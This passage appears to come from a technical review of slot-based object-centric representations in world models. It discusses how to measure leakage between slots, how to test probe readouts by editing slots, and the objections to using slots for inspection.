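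Even after cleaning, slots led pixels by less than two points. On scenes without overlap, pixels scored higher, at 97.2 percent against 83.8 percent for the cleaned slots. The cleaned score also fell to 64.8 percent when all the objects in a training scene had the same color and material. This weakness is relevant to kitchens, where matching sets of cups and plates are common.

COAT does not measure leakage between slots, though. Suppose $u$ is a perfectly separated description of a scene and a model stores $z = Ru$, where the matrix $R$ mixes the entries of all the objects. Then

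$$z_B - z_A + z_C = R(u_B - u_A + u_C) = R u_D = z_D$$

so the mixed representation gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues confirmed this by mixing the true object attributes with a random matrix, which still scored 1. The model that stores $c+p$ in one slot and $c-p$ in the other would pass as well.

Leakage requires a test of the wrong slot. An observer can match slots to objects by mask, then train a probe to predict the plate's properties from the cup's slot. The score needs a baseline, because one object's properties can reveal something about another's even without leakage. Suppose a cup and a plate are at random positions on a shelf of length 1, with centers at least 0.25 apart. If the cup is at the left end, the plate must be further right. A probe that knows only the cup's position can then predict the plate's position with an $R^2$ of

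$$\frac{11/384}{3/32} = \frac{11}{36} \approx 0.31$$

where the numerator is the variance of the best prediction and the denominator is the variance of the plate's position. A wrong-slot score of 0.31 would therefore be no evidence of leakage. The right baseline is a probe that receives the cup's true properties instead of its slot, and any score above it comes from information about the plate in the cup's slot. Color is easier to test in CLEVR, where objects get their colors independently and a probe without leakage would be right about one time in eight.

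With more than two objects, the probe also needs an input that specifies which neighbor to describe. This can be the neighbor's position, and the probe then predicts the color of the object there. The baseline probe should get the same input.

In the measurements described earlier, Brady and colleagues found some leakage between slots, while Kabra and colleagues found that SIMONe's vectors did not reveal the positions of other objects. Some design choices make leakage more likely. Patches in a pretrained Transformer exchange information before Slot Attention groups them, so a slot with a perfect mask can still contain information about the plate. Dynamics models exchange information between slots to predict collisions, so predicted slots probably leak more than encoded ones.

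Some of this leakage is useful. A slot that encodes "about to be hit" must contain some information about the other object. Leakage harms inspection mainly when it changes a probe's readings of the slot's own object. To test for this, an observer can render a scene with a cup and a white plate, change only the plate's color to red, and check whether the probe's readings for the cup change.

### Editing a slot to test a readout

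A probe can read a property accurately even if the model makes no use of it. For example, in a simple task of moving between two rooms, Maes and colleagues found that a linear probe read the agent's position almost perfectly from LeWM (a correlation of 0.996) and less accurately from DINO-WM (0.824), yet DINO-WM planned better.

An observer can find out whether the model uses a property by changing the slot and seeing what follows. With a broadcast decoder, part of the answer comes from the architecture. If $m_k$ is slot k's share of each pixel and $y_k$ its picture, deleting slot j gives

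$$y' = \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{m_k}{1 - m_j} \odot y_k$$

When a slot is deleted, the other slots' pictures stay the same, and their shares of each pixel grow to fill the gap. Suppose a cube's slot has 90 percent of a pixel and two background slots have 6 and 4 percent. After the cube's slot is deleted, the background slots have 60 and 40 percent. Their colors at that pixel hardly affected the training loss, so the area behind the cube may look strange even if the slots are well separated.

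Exchanging slots between scenes is more informative. If the cube's slot from one scene replaces the ball's slot in another, the cube should appear where it stood in its original scene, because the slot encodes its position. If the ball's shadow remains, another slot encoded the shadow. Transformer decoders such as STEVE's draw the image from all slots together, so the equation doesn't apply and an exchange could change the whole picture.

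Testing a particular readout requires a smaller edit. For a linear position probe $p = w \cdot s + b$, the smallest change to the slot that moves the reading by $\Delta$ is

$$s' = s + \Delta\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

If editing the slot to shift the probe's reading by $\Delta$ also moves the decoded cup by $\Delta$, the probe reads numbers that the decoder uses. If the cup stays where it was, the slot may store the position twice, in a nonlinear form for the decoder and a linear form that only the probe uses. The probe would then be accurate on every ordinary image but wouldn't show the position the decoder uses. The edit may also fail because the edited slot $s'$ is unlike any slot the decoder was trained on. In a simulator, an observer can check this by moving the cup by $\Delta$, encoding the new image and comparing its slot with $s'$.

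The same edit can test a rollout if it is consistent over time. SlotFormer's Transformer receives the slots of up to 15 observed frames, so moving a ball only in the last one creates a sudden jump, which the model may continue as a high velocity. Shifting the ball by the same amount in every observed frame avoids this. The predicted path should then shift with the ball, and a collision should disappear if the ball now passes well clear of the other object.

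If moving the plate in slot space does not change a plan that passes close to it, the planner is not using the plate's position, whatever the slot contains. The planners used with LeWM and C-JEPA sample hundreds of random action sequences, so two runs on identical slots can give different plans. The comparison therefore needs the same random numbers before and after the edit, or enough runs to measure the ordinary variation.

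Evidence from existing systems is less direct. *Neural Slot Interpreters* introduced NSI, a method that ties slots to labels during training. It turns a list of each object's properties, such as color, shape and position, into a vector and assigns that vector to the most similar slot. Training raises the total similarity between an image and its own labels and lowers it for mismatched pairs. NSI can assign several objects to the same slot, so it doesn't assume that each slot holds exactly one.

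A classifier was trained on NSI's slots to recognize classes that depend on the attributes and relations of objects, using images where other attributes were misleading clues. It did better than a classifier trained on image patches, while using 25 times fewer vectors. With labels for only 100 scenes, its accuracy was within three percentage points of its accuracy with all labels. Its attention maps gave more weight to the slots that mattered for the class rule, whereas maps from slots trained without labels had little or no relation to the rule.

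These maps suggest that the classifier used the right objects, but attention can be misleading here for the same reasons as in SOLD and STICA. If the rule requires a large cube, one could test this directly by replacing the large cube's slot with a small cube's slot and checking whether the predicted class changes. The result also doesn't carry over to slots learned without labels, because NSI's labels shaped the slots themselves.

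The attribution step in AwGA comes closer to a causal test, because it measures how much an answer changes when each slot is changed slightly. Singh and colleagues found low overlaps between the most influential slots and the relevant objects, so we can't assume that a readable slot is also the one the model uses. But testing only small changes can miss a large effect. If an answer depends on whether a cup is present, slightly changing its slot may do nothing, while deleting the slot would reverse the answer.

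### The case against slots

One objection is that slot research has optimized the wrong thing. Rubinstein and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field's usual benchmark, finding objects without labels, is a poor proxy for what slots are supposed to provide, such as generalizing to unfamiliar scenes. Singh and colleagues cite this argument and report results consistent with it. FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of four models on a set of everyday photographs but the lowest accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the two scores was -0.2.

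This negative value is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four models and depends entirely on FT-DINOSAUR. The other three rank in the same order on both measures. FT-DINOSAUR is also the only one that fine-tunes its pretrained network, which Singh and colleagues suggest may have damaged its features. Mask quality matters for inspection regardless, because an observer uses the mask to identify which object a slot describes. In the planning experiments of Nazirjonov and colleagues, better masks were also associated with more successful plans on PushT.

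A more serious objection is that pretrained networks may already do most of the separation of a scene into objects. DINOSAUR finds objects by clustering the features of a frozen network, which works only if patches of the same object already have similar features. Zhou and colleagues chose DINOv2 for their planner partly because they think its features have an object-centric bias. An observer could even do without slots by taking each object's mask from a separate segmentation model and averaging the patch features inside it. This would give one vector per object, and the masks would probably be better than Slot Attention's.

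Segmenting the camera image may well be the better readout for an observed frame, but a reviewer of a world model wants to know what the model predicts will happen. DINO-WM predicts patch features for future frames, which have no camera image to segment. The reviewer would have to decode the prediction into a picture and segment that, and errors in either step could look like errors in the prediction. A slot model can track an object's identity in its predictions without either step, as long as objects don't swap slots or split between them.

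Slots also leave out information. The language-model tests showed the largest deficits on questions about attributes and relations in photographs, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that many slot models did worse on more complex datasets. They advise learning slots on top of a pretrained network, which kept most of the accuracy and made the facts easier to extract. A reviewer could also use slots to follow individual objects and the full patch features to check for anything the slots missed, such as an eighth object on the table.

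All of these comparisons use a trained network to read the representations, and people may rank the representations differently. People can't combine facts spread over 196 vectors as a Transformer can, and unlike a Transformer, they can mistake a clean picture for a correct one. To measure the difference, researchers could show reviewers the same predicted futures as decoded video alone, or as decoded video with a mask, position and velocity for each slot. Some of the futures should contain deliberate errors, such as a cup that passes through a plate, and some of the slots should be swapped or split. They could then measure how many wrong predictions the reviewers catch, how long they take, and how often a confident but wrong slot reading leads them to accept an error they would have noticed in the plain video.
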